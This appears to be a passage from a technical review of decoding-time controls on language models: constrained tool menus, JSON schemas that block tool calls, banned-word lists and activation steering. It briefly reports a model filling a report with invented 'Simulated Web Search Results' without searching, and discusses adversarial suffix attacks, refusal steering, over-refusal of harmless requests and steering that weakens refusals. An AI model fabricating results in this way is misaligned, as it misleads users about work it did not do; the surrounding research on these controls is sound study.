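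Uncertainty in the output tokens is a weak warning sign for bad tool calls. Malagnino and colleagues tried to use this uncertainty to filter out such calls from six models on an adapted version of MetaTool. At a threshold that blocked 5% of necessary calls, the filter stopped only 6.9% of inappropriate ones.

### Two failed predictions about Korean

*Repair, Not Improvement* registered two predictions about language before collecting its data. One was that the menu would break more Korean abstentions than English ones, because a model reading Korean puts more probability on tokens outside an English menu. The masked probability was higher in Korean, with a median of 0.66 for the 1.7B model compared with 0.38 in English, but the menu did not break more Korean abstentions than English ones.

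To compare the languages fairly, the study counted only questions on which the model had correctly abstained in both languages under the one-line limit. Over five runs, the 0.6B model then lost 100 abstentions only in English and 15 only in Korean, and the 4B model lost 59 and 4. The 1.7B model lost 50 and 65, which are too close to show a difference between the languages.

In all three models, language still predicted which abstentions broke after the analysis controlled for masked probability. This contradicted the other prediction, that masked probability would account for any difference between the languages. The amount of probability a mask removes is evidently not enough to predict the damage, even within a single model.

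### The same kind of menu on other models

*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) had earlier used a JSON schema to enforce a MetaTool menu that included "None". It compared this with unconstrained generation but had no one-line condition. The table shows how often, in per cent, the models correctly declined to call a tool when none fitted.

| Model | Unconstrained | Menu |
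|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 66.2 |

The suggested explanation, that the menu biases a model towards naming a tool, fits the first row but not the two Llama models. A simpler pattern is that models that were bad at declining to call a tool without the menu improved with it. The same tendency appeared in the sixteen-model comparison.

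The tool names on the menu also affect performance. When Lee, Song and colleagues replaced them with names that Qwen2.5-3B tended to generate from the tools' descriptions, the model's score with the menu rose from 60.9% to 74.5%.

### When a schema blocks the tool call

Enforced JSON can also do the opposite and stop a model from calling any tool. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) describe noticing this in a business system that was supposed to look up a buyer online and then report in JSON. They tested six open-weight models with 20 to 397 billion parameters. All six called a tool every time when tools were available without a schema, but none ever did when a schema was also enforced. GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, called tools in both conditions.

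Qwen models open a tool call with a tag in angle brackets, but the JSON object that the schema required has to open with a brace. The mask therefore gives the angle bracket a probability of zero at the start of the reply, so the model cannot begin a call. Li and colleagues state that the mask forbids the bracket throughout the reply. That claim is too strong, because JSON allows angle brackets inside quoted text, but a tag there would be part of a field's value and would not start a tool call.

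An API setting that required a tool call made no difference, and neither did fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning changes the scores a model computes, and the mask acts on those scores afterwards.

The models still had to fill in the report, and the following outputs were all valid JSON. GPT-OSS-20B returned empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B had not searched but entered "Simulated Web Search Results" as the buyer's background. Some replies set a field called "need_search" to true, although no search followed.

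The main comparison used a single prompt, run five times per condition, but more than 200 varied requests to one Qwen model gave the same result. Li and colleagues traced the mask only for Qwen's call format in one serving program, so its role in the other model families is an inference, though an unreachable token would produce the observed result of exactly zero. Letting the models use their tools first and enforcing the schema in a second pass restored the call rate to 100% and kept the JSON valid.

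In the router tests, "None" was always available, so the outcome depended on which option each model was likely to choose, and it varied in size and direction. The JSON schema made the tool call unavailable, regardless of what the model would otherwise have chosen. Someone who only counted tool calls might mistake their absence for caution.

### From small models to large ones

Of these findings, the blocked tool call applies most directly to large models as well, because a mask removes a token regardless of the model's size. Whether a call is blocked depends on the call format and the serving software.

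The losses from a menu that includes "None" are much harder to extrapolate. In English, they shrank from 29.5 points for the 0.6B Qwen3 model to 8.8 for the 4B one, but they showed no such trend in Korean. All three models belong to one family and ran on one serving program. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, enforced a tool-call schema on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For the two models whose calls were already valid, the schema did not change how many calls were correct. Correct abstention ranged from 46% for Mistral-7B to 91.5% for Qwen3-8B, but Verma did not compare abstention with and without the schema.

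When they write freely, large models often recognise that a tool is missing. Tasks of this kind were the easiest in Liu and colleagues' benchmark, where the models got both tasks right in 67% of pairs on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.7%, but GPT-4o scored only 38.0%.

A model's size is also a poor guide to how well it declines to call a tool. In the unconstrained MetaTool tests by Lee, Song and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B declined correctly 63.7% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B, which reasoned before answering, did so 93.2% of the time. A menu enforced from the first token would prevent that reasoning, so it could greatly reduce correct declines even in a model that otherwise declines well.

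None of these studies applied a tool menu to a frontier model. A developer who plans to do so can run the same three conditions on requests that no tool can serve, and score those requests separately from the rest.

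## Banned-word lists

A banned-word list names the words a model may not write and permits all others. At most steps the list changes nothing, because the model gives the banned words almost no probability. When a banned word is the likely next one, the list can cause problems, depending on how the software applies the ban and whether the model has another good way to continue.

### Banning a word by its first token

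Bans act on tokens, so a word made of several tokens is hard to ban on its own. *Antislop* gives the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". When the model is about to write "cat", the text doesn't yet show whether "atonic" will follow. A plain token ban therefore has to forbid the token "cat" everywhere, which also blocks the word "cat" and every other word that begins with that token.

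Banning "atonic" instead of "cat" would block fewer words, but the ban would take effect too late. The model would already have written "the patient lay cat" and would have to continue from there. Banning first tokens blocks more ordinary words as the list grows, because many ordinary words start with the same tokens as the banned ones.

### Four ways to remove the same phrases

*Antislop* measured how much a language model's writing suffers when the clichés that models overuse, often called "slop", are suppressed. To find these clichés, the researchers had each model write 2,000 stories and divided the frequency of each word or phrase by its frequency in human writing. The name "Elara" appeared about 85,500 times as often in Gemma-3-12B's stories as in the human text. The researchers then used four methods to suppress lists of 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 such patterns in Gemma's output. GPT-5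 scored 1,000 stories per condition on spelling, coherence, repetition and overall quality. Without suppression, the average score was 67.8 out of 100.

Banning tokens with a logit bias of −100 cut the score to 28 when the list had 8,000 patterns. The stories became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent.

The backtracking sampler removed every banned pattern without lowering quality. It blocks "cat" only when "atonic" follows, and it can catch patterns that a list of tokens can't describe, such as "It's not X, it's Y", which some models use about six times as often as people do. However, it slows generation because it discards text each time it goes back. Throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 patterns and by 96% with 8,000. *Antislop* describes these as worst cases, since few applications need lists that long and the version tested added further delays.

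The other two methods fine-tune the model rather than control decoding, but they show what a developer can gain by training once instead of correcting every reply. Both learn from the sampler's corrections. If a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and the next token would be "Elara", the sampler records alternatives such as "Nadia" and "Freya". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method, trains the model to prefer one alternative to the rejected token. Final token preference optimisation (FTPO), which *Antislop* introduces, promotes several alternatives at once and stops when they lead the rejected token by a set margin. It also penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens. The table shows the percentage of banned patterns each method removed and its quality score.

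| Patterns on the list | FTPO: removed | FTPO: quality | DPO: removed | DPO: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 92.4 | 68.9 | 82.0 | 63.0 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 80.6 | 58.2 |
| 8,000 | 83.4 | 67.5 | 81.4 | 54.6 |

FTPO never lowered quality more than half a point below the original model's. DPO lowered it by 5 to 13 points, although the paper's text gives the range as 6 to 15. DPO also narrowed the model's vocabulary. It scored 74 with the longest list, and FTPO scored 95, on a measure of lexical diversity that sets the original model at 100.

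The comparison is somewhat unfair to DPO. The researchers trained with both methods until the model preferred the alternatives in 85% of the examples, but DPO began to damage the writing at about 40%. With a more cautious setting, DPO reduced quality by less than 1% but removed only 75% of the patterns on a list of 1,000, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO also had difficulties with Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers trained only that model's output layer to avoid damaging its text, and removed 66% of the patterns.

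GPT-5's scores measure incoherence, not whether banning words changed a story's content. Such changes hardly matter for clichés, since a princess can be called Nadia as easily as Elara, but other banned words have no equally good substitute.

### A soft ban worked through

*Antislop* considers a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is on the list. After writing "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next most probable token, "Mural", a probability of 0.0005. In a soft ban, the sampler multiplies the banned token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban.

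At s = 0.2 the multiplier is one hundredth, so the probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.0099, which is still about 20 times that of "Mural". The sampler also discards any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's, here one tenth. This removes "Mural" and leaves "Tapestry" as the only candidate, so the essay keeps its subject. The sampler then ignores this occurrence of the word so that it doesn't backtrack endlessly.

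At s = 0.4 the multiplier is one ten-thousandth. The probability of "Tapestry" falls to 0.000099, about a fifth that of "Mural", so a sampler choosing between the two would pick "Mural" about five times in six. "Mural" becomes the more likely word at a strength of roughly 0.33. At s = 1 the multiplier is one in ten billion, effectively a complete ban.

In the researchers' tests at s = 0.4, the sampler removed 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary stories but allowed a banned phrase when the prompt told the model to use it three times. That instruction presumably makes the phrase more than 10,000 times as probable as any alternative.

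With the same numbers, a complete ban can produce nonsense. Removing "Tapestry" leaves a total probability of 0.01, so rescaling multiplies every remaining token's probability by 100. "Mural" rises from 0.0005 to 0.05. The other 0.95 is spread over at least 19 tokens, none more likely than "Mural", which may include misspellings, stray punctuation and fragments of unrelated words. Random sampling will usually pick one of these. The model then has to continue from a token that doesn't fit, and with thousands of banned tokens, another misfit soon follows. Greedy decoding would pick "Mural" instead, and the model might then write a fluent essay about murals instead of tapestries.

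### Bans on words in the game of Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for another player to guess, without using five related words printed on a card. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 Italian cards to compare ways of forbidding words. The models wrote descriptions of up to 30 words. In one condition, the prompt listed the forbidden words. In another, a mask banned, from the start, tokens matching the forbidden words or their stems. A third condition used backtracking, one word at a time. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that avoided the target word, the forbidden words and related forms of the forbidden words.

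| Model | No restriction | Prompt | Token ban | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

The bans stopped nearly all the forbidden words. Most of the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word, which was not on the list. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b used the target word in 17.5% of descriptions under either ban, compared with 3.1% when the prompt listed the forbidden words and 12.9% with no restriction.

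Unlike backtracking, which banned nothing in advance, the token ban also removed many harmless words. It blocked 469 tokens per card on average and 2,171 for "accipicchia", an exclamation of surprise. One of that card's forbidden entries was the phrase "per la miseria", so the software banned the Italian words for "for" and "the", along with many tokens that begin with the same letters.

Eight people then tried to guess the targets from the models' descriptions. They were right 38% of the time for descriptions written under bans and 23% of the time for prompted ones. These percentages match 24 correct guesses out of 63 and 15 out of 64, a difference that chance could plausibly produce (p ≈ 0.07). A test with Gemma as the guesser gave a similar result. For Gemma's own descriptions, the target was among the ten most likely answers for 25% of the unrestricted ones, 17% of those written under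 bans and 11% of the prompted ones. Bans therefore seem to remove some information, but less than prompts do.

Candussio and colleagues suggest that a ban pushes the model towards precise paraphrases, while a model that is only instructed not to use the words writes vague descriptions to avoid them. They did not count synonyms or paraphrases, so this explanation is untested. The guesses do show that a description can still convey an idea without its most obvious words. This is the aim of Taboo, but a developer who bans words to keep a subject out of the output would count it as a failure.

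Models played the game poorly under every method. People guessed the target from other people's descriptions 85% to 95% of the time. About 16% of the model descriptions in the guessing test were nonsensical or unrelated to the target, though some of these were fluent. Under a ban, Gemma described "semolino" (semolina) as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear or light rain, an error that a grammar or coherence score would not detect.

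The researchers also tried to suppress the ideas behind the forbidden words by steering Gemma's activations away from them. Only 56% of the resulting descriptions obeyed the rules. Of the steered descriptions used in the guessing test, 45% switched into another language, compared with 6% under the bans.

### Toxicity filters and minority dialects

Developers used word bans against offensive text well before they used them against clichés. In *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), Gehman and colleagues set the probability of listed swear words and slurs to zero in GPT-2, an early language model. Such a ban can miss insults and threats that contain none of the listed words. The ban reduced toxic output less than further training on non-toxic text did, and no method they tried was fully reliable.

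Banned-word lists also remove harmless text, and they affect some groups of speakers more than others. Dodge and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a large collection of web text from which every page containing a blocklisted word had been removed. The filter had removed pages in African American English and Hispanic-aligned English at much higher rates than pages in white-aligned English. That list was applied to training data, but a list used during decoding would affect the same vocabulary. Because a list doesn't account for who is speaking, it can block a word that is offensive in one community even when it is ordinary or affectionate in the speaker's own.

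More elaborate methods had a similar effect. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu et al., 2021) tested techniques that relied on toxicity data or classifiers instead of a word list. They made models worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. The researchers traced the problem to datasets in which such language was associated with toxic labels, so the methods learned to avoid the dialect along with the abuse.

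Later tools still carry this risk. *Antislop* lists the suppression of legitimate dialects and minority styles among its possible harms. Its software builds word lists by comparing a model's output with a human baseline drawn from general word frequencies, Reddit stories and old books, so an expression that is common in a community but rare in that baseline could look like a cliché. The researchers recommend that a person review any list before use, and the software can exempt chosen words. Their experiments covered only clichés and left toxic text to future work. Some newer safety filters use a guard model, which checks the text as a whole instead of looking for listed words.

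### Banning "wait" in reasoning traces

Reasoning models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. The trace often includes words such as "Wait" and "Hmm", after which the model checks a step or tries another approach. Models can keep doing this long after they have found the answer, so researchers have tried to shorten traces by banning the words that introduce these checks.

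Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned 17 words, including "wait", "but", "however", "check" and "maybe". Their method, NoWait, bans every token that contains one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", which the researchers excluded by hand. The table shows percentage accuracy on three mathematics competitions before and after the ban.

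| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3, then 95.5 | 73.3, then 71.3 | 66.7, then 68.0 | 16% to 31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0, then 96.0 | 70.0, then 69.3 | 59.3, then 62.7 | 23% to 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5, then 96.7 | 81.3, then 83.3 | 66.7, then 64.4 | 13% to 16% |

The ban did little or no harm to these models. The small differences mean little because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a change of two points over five runs is three answers in 150. Some of the larger gains may come from shorter traces, since a trace that reached the length limit before finishing was scored as wrong.

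The models also still checked their work without the banned words. On one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B derived essentially the same result five times before the ban. Under the ban, it discarded a false root and verified the solution once. As in the Taboo study, the model could still express much of what the banned words had expressed.

*First Try Matters* (2025) offers a likely reason such bans can be harmless. In eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks, reflection mostly confirmed the model's existing answer and seldom corrected it. *ReflCtrl* (2025) reduced reflection by steering activations instead of banning words and also found little loss of accuracy, especially in larger and stronger models.

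Three smaller Qwen3 models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, did worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They were trained to reason by imitating a stronger model's traces (distillation), whereas Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues conclude that distilled models depend on the banned words to structure their reasoning. But the distilled models were also smaller, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of training from that of size.

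Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking lost between 1.8 and 7.3 points on questions about images, and its traces shrank by 40% to 60%. A shorter trace can also explain less. Wang and colleagues print abridged traces from another model, QvQ-72B, which was asked how a pendulum's energy changed in a video. The original trace considers the physics of several possibilities. The trace under the ban describes a woman's gestures, calls the video well structured and gives the same answer, without discussing energy in the portion shown. Wang and colleagues present this as more direct reasoning, but a reader would learn very little from it about why the model chose that answer.

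### Why the studies of "wait" disagree

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, banned eight such words in a distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters. If distilled models depend on these words, it should have suffered badly, but its mean score on six mathematics benchmarks only slipped from 41.5 to 40.9, while its replies became about a third shorter. (The paper reports averages of 43.9 and 44.0, which don't match the means of its own columns.)

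The length limit may explain much of the difference. Ding and colleagues stopped every reply at 8,192 tokens, and the model's unrestricted replies on AIME 2024 averaged 7,410, so many must have been cut off. With the ban, the share of failures caused by excessive reflection or truncation fell from 86% to 37%. The gain from replies that now finished in time could have offset the ban's damage to reasoning. Wang and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens, so shortening replies could help far less.

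Ding and colleagues also found that, in the replies that used "wait" most, the model had given the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. Banning it there removes nearly nine-tenths of the probability, yet accuracy hardly changed. Probability was similarly concentrated on one word in the tapestry example, but the outcome was very different, because an essay on tapestry needs the word, while a calculation can usually go on without "wait". The effect of a ban therefore depends less on how much probability it removes than on how good the remaining continuations are.

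Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about these words in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. They estimated how much a model's activations at each step revealed about the correct answer and found a few sharp peaks, often at words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait". Banning the tokens at these peaks clearly reduced accuracy in mathematics, while banning the same number of randomly chosen other tokens had little effect.

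This result conflicts with NoWait less than it appears to. The tokens Qian and colleagues banned also included "So", "Let", "Therefore" and "To", which introduce ordinary steps of an argument as well as second thoughts. The comparison with random tokens is also weak unless those tokens were equally common. Most tokens in a vocabulary almost never occur in a mathematical solution, so banning them removes almost no probability. The experiment shows that a model needs its common connecting words, but not that "wait" in particular is essential.

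The decline was uneven, and accuracy sometimes rose as the list grew. Qian and colleagues noticed that when they banned "Wait", a model might write "But wait" instead, since the capitalised and lower-case forms are different tokens. NoWait prevents this by banning every variant. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival way to shorten reasoning, objects that suppressing all such words can disrupt reasoning and reduce accuracy. The results for the smaller Qwen3 models support this objection, but those for the 32-billion-parameter models do not.

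Training can teach a model when the banned words are useful. Ding and colleagues had their model write half of its practice answers with the ban on and half without it, then rewarded correct answers and gave extra weight to those written under the ban. Without the ban, the trained model's mean score rose to 44.7, and its replies were about 16% shorter than the original model's. Much of the gain came from the extra training, since ordinary reinforcement learning reached 43.7. As with FTPO, the ban helped produce training examples, and the finished model did not need it during decoding.

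### Blocking the end of the reasoning

Software can also lengthen a reasoning model's trace by banning the special token that the model writes to end its reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *s1* on a 32-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples. In some conditions, they also added a word to the trace each time they blocked the token. The table shows accuracy in per cent after they had blocked the token twice.

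| Condition | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No block | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Block only | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Block, then "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Block, then "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Block, then "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

With the block alone, the model answered 14 fewer of the 500 MATH-500 questions correctly than it did unblocked, and about 5 fewer of the 198 GPQA questions. Adding "Wait" removed those losses, and the model then got about four more GPQA questions and one more AIME problem right than it did unblocked. Blocking the token more often, and adding "Wait" each time, raised the AIME score to 56.7%, or two problems in 30 above the unblocked score. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and would have stopped there. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and found three.

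The block alone probably did worse because a model about to stop has put most of its probability on stopping. The mask removes that option and leaves only unlikely continuations, as it did with "tapestry". Adding "Wait" gives the model a familiar way to continue, because its training traces contain many rechecks that begin this way.

The benefit levelled off after six blocks. Muennighoff and colleagues report that blocking the token too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

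## Steering applied to every token

A banned-word list doesn't affect most steps, but basic activation steering alters every step. The software adds the same vector at each token, even where the text is unrelated to the behaviour the developer wants to change. This often produces the intended change, but it also changes other behaviours, and common tests can miss the damage.

### A refusal feature and a philosophy feature

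In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more harmful requests without retraining it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond roughly to a topic or a kind of behaviour. They steered the model by clamping a feature, which means holding its value at a high number, and then converting the list back into activations for the next layer.

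To find a refusal feature, the researchers asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They then tested candidates by clamping them on 250 prompts and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals of harmful requests. The table gives percentages.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
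|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Feature clamped at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |

Steering made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 with the feature set to 10, and 28 with it set to 12, so the model became no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A safety instruction in the prompt kept the gap at 51 points and left the knowledge and mathematics scores almost unchanged, but it stopped fewer harmful requests than steering did.

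The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so over-caution did not cause its lower scores. On MMLU, which offers four options, the model picked C far more often than any other letter. Someone reading one of those answers would see no sign that steering had influenced it.

O'Brien and colleagues also amplified a feature for Western philosophy, to test whether the problem was specific to refusal. Philosophy appeared in the model's replies to unrelated prompts, and its benchmark scores fell, in some cases further than with the refusal feature. The model also produced the false claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The loss therefore seems to come from clamping a feature hard, whatever the feature represents. Steering Llama 3.1 8B towards refusal lowered its MMLU score by 9 points, so the loss isn't limited to Phi-3 Mini.

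Gentler steering did less harm. Clamping two refusal features at only 4 lowered MMLU by 3 points, and GSM8K rose slightly. Attacks that add a computed string of characters to a harmful request succeeded 13% of the time, down from 54%. However, the researchers had computed those strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who knew about the steering could compute new ones. Clamping the same two features at 12 cut MMLU to 26%, about the same as guessing.

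### Extracting a vector from examples

The more common kind of steering vector, which doesn't require an autoencoder, is the difference between a model's average activations on text that shows a behaviour and on text that doesn't. The subtraction cancels what the two groups share and keeps whatever differs, including differences the developer didn't intend. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, one tracking politeness and the other tracking length. If polite examples average (5, 4) and blunt ones average (1, 2), the vector is (4, 2). Adding it makes replies more polite but also longer, because the polite examples happened to be longer. Real activations contain thousands of unlabelled numbers, so a developer can't simply read off what else a vector contains.

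Researchers try to limit these accidents by pairing their examples. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) used five pairs of instructions for each trait. One instruction in each pair asked for the trait, and the other asked for a neutral manner. They asked the model the same 20 questions under each instruction and averaged the activations over the 200 replies, 100 for each type of instruction.

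Researchers usually add the vector near the middle of the network. The right layer varies between models, so they test several and keep one where the vector reliably changes the intended behaviour.

### Why strong steering costs fluency

A layer represents many features as directions, and those directions overlap. If another feature's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the steering vector, then moving the activation 10 units along the vector also moves it 3 units along that feature. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) defines the damage as the average of the squares of these unwanted movements. With plain addition, doubling the strength doubles every unwanted movement, which quadruples the damage.

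Adding a large vector can also push activations outside the range that the later layers were trained on. Generating text token by token probably makes this worse, because the model takes its own altered output as input while the software keeps adding the vector.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered models towards 500 concepts at varying strengths. With every steering method, replies became steadily less relevant to the user's instruction as the strength rose. When the researchers steered at earlier layers, the concept also faded once the strength passed a certain point.

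### Side effects across 67 behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured what else changes when one behaviour is steered. They listed 67 behaviours, from explaining code to detecting harmful intent, and built a difference-of-means vector for each. They tested the vectors on Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, adding each one at every token of the prompt and the reply. On each model, between 47 and 52 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for, and only those behaviours counted as steered in the results.

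For each vector, the researchers first found the widest range of strengths that left the text intact, meaning that its perplexity rose by no more than 20% and it did not become too repetitive. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the unsteered model. Three of the vectors for Gemma-3-4B later turned out to have exceeded their limits. The researchers then ran 96 prompts at five strengths within the range, four times each. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, angry complaints and borderline-harmful questions. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, three as yes or no and the rest from 1 to 4.

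The researchers summarised these scores in a table called a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. For each cell, they fitted a straight line to each prompt's scores against steering strength, then averaged the slopes over the prompts. Multiplying the average slope by the width of the strength range gives the total change. If the strength runs from −0.06 to 0.06 and the score rises by 8 points per unit of strength, the total change is 0.12 × 8, or 0.96 points.

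| Model | Pairs tested | Pairs with a significant side effect | Side effects per steered behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 3,432 | 1,124 (33%) | 22 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 3,432 | 1,676 (49%) | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,102 | 1,562 (50%) | 33 |

The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, measured from the strongest steering against a behaviour to the strongest steering towards it. A developer who starts from the unsteered model would therefore see roughly half that change. Some effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered the score for giving examples by 0.92. Random vectors at 7.5 times the normal strength changed scores by only about 0.007, so the effects come from the particular directions rather than from disturbing the model in general.

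The counts exaggerate the variety of the side effects. A single pattern, from terse to elaborate answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in the matrix. A reply that explains more will probably score higher on initiative, depth and use of examples, which the matrix counts separately. But elaboration doesn't explain all the side effects, since about half of the significant ones remained largely unchanged when the researchers removed this pattern.

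Because the researchers had screened out degenerate text, these changes occur mostly in fluent replies. A developer who checks only whether steered replies read well would miss them, and a user could easily mistake the extra initiative or the missing examples for the model's normal behaviour.

### Predicting side effects from similarity

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity of two steering vectors is a poor guide to whether one will affect the other's behaviour, though developers sometimes use it for this. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Similarity can't predict this difference, because it is the same in both directions. The best of several similarity measures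 explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

They also tested a common safety check, in which a steering vector is considered unlikely to weaken refusals if it has low similarity to the direction that controls refusal. This similarity correlated with the measured effect on refusal at only 0.01 to 0.24, which is too weak to rely on.

The check matters because steering a model towards a harmless trait can weaken its refusals, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026). In five of the six models they tested, however, the steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected compliance with harmful requests. The exception was the smallest model, which had 3 billion parameters, and Ong and colleagues ran their check on a model with 4 billion. Size may therefore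 explain some of the disagreement, although the two teams also measured refusal differently. Low similarity isn't good evidence that steering a model is safe until someone has tested the check on that model.

Ong and colleagues propose a better forecast that needs only unsteered text. They trained one linear model to recognise each behaviour from the activations, and another to estimate how a change at the steering layer affects a layer four or five layers later. In the 10% of cases with the strongest predicted effects, the combined forecast predicted the direction of the change correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It predicted the size of the change less accurately, because size depends mainly on how easily the affected behaviour changes under any steering.

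All these results rely on scores from a language model. A second model, from another developer, ranked replies in nearly the same order. But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 of the behaviours without seeing the model's scores, only four behaviours reached the level of agreement the researchers had set in advance. The evidence that steering changes many things at once is strong, but we can be less confident that the individual behaviours are named correctly.

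### Coherence lost while test scores hold

Izawa and colleagues found that steered text can become incoherent without much change in the scores researchers usually check. They used steering vectors to push Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, sycophantic and humorous ones. GPT-4.1 mini scored each reply for the persona and for coherence. As steering strength increased, coherence fell in both directions, but it fell sooner and faster when steering towards a persona.

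MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at steering strengths that made the replies incoherent. The exception was a persona that made up facts. Scores on an instruction-following test fell modestly, but only after coherence had collapsed. Perplexity was also a poor indicator of incoherence. In Qwen, it worsened about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell far more in one of them.

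The MMLU scores may have stayed steady because Izawa and colleagues added the vector only to the tokens of the reply. An MMLU answer can be a single letter, so the steering had little opportunity to affect the result. In a long reply, however, each odd sentence becomes part of the context for the next.

O'Brien and colleagues found the reverse, with MMLU scores falling by almost half while the text stayed broadly coherent. Neither a knowledge test nor a coherence score can therefore replace the other.

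The judge also marked replies down for made-up facts and confusion, so a low score could mean that a reply was fluent but false rather than garbled. The finding also casts some doubt on how Ong and colleagues screened their replies, since they relied partly on perplexity. Some incoherent replies may have passed, but they are unlikely to account for most of the side effects, given the limits on strength and repetition.

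### Choosing a less damaging change

Nguyen and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by choosing the altered activation more carefully. Their method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and sets how closely the activation must point towards the steering vector. If the steering vector is the north pole of a globe, this requirement picks out a line of latitude, and every point on the line counts as equally well steered. An older method called Slerp takes the shortest route to the line. COAST searches along the line for the point that disturbs other features least:

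minimise (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), with |x| = 1 and d · x = c

Here h is the original activation, x is the altered one and d is the steering direction, all scaled to length 1. The required closeness is c. The matrix Σ records how strongly, and in what combinations, the model uses its activations on ordinary text. Moving along a heavily used direction is penalized more, so COAST avoids those directions where it can.

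The researchers tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For the same change in the target behaviour, accuracy on six standard tasks was up to 20% higher than with plain addition, and generation was at most 4% slower than without steering.

COAST's average accuracy differed from Slerp's by only about 0.3 points, though, and was slightly lower on two of the four models. Each task had only 100 questions, too few for such small differences to be meaningful. Most of the gain over plain addition therefore seems to come from keeping the activation's length fixed, which Slerp already does, and little from COAST's search for a less damaging point.

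The researchers also report that accuracy falls as their damage measure rises, with correlations stronger than −0.9 in one model. But they obtained the data points by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering both raises the damage measure and lowers accuracy. So almost any measure of how far the activation had moved would probably have shown a similar correlation.

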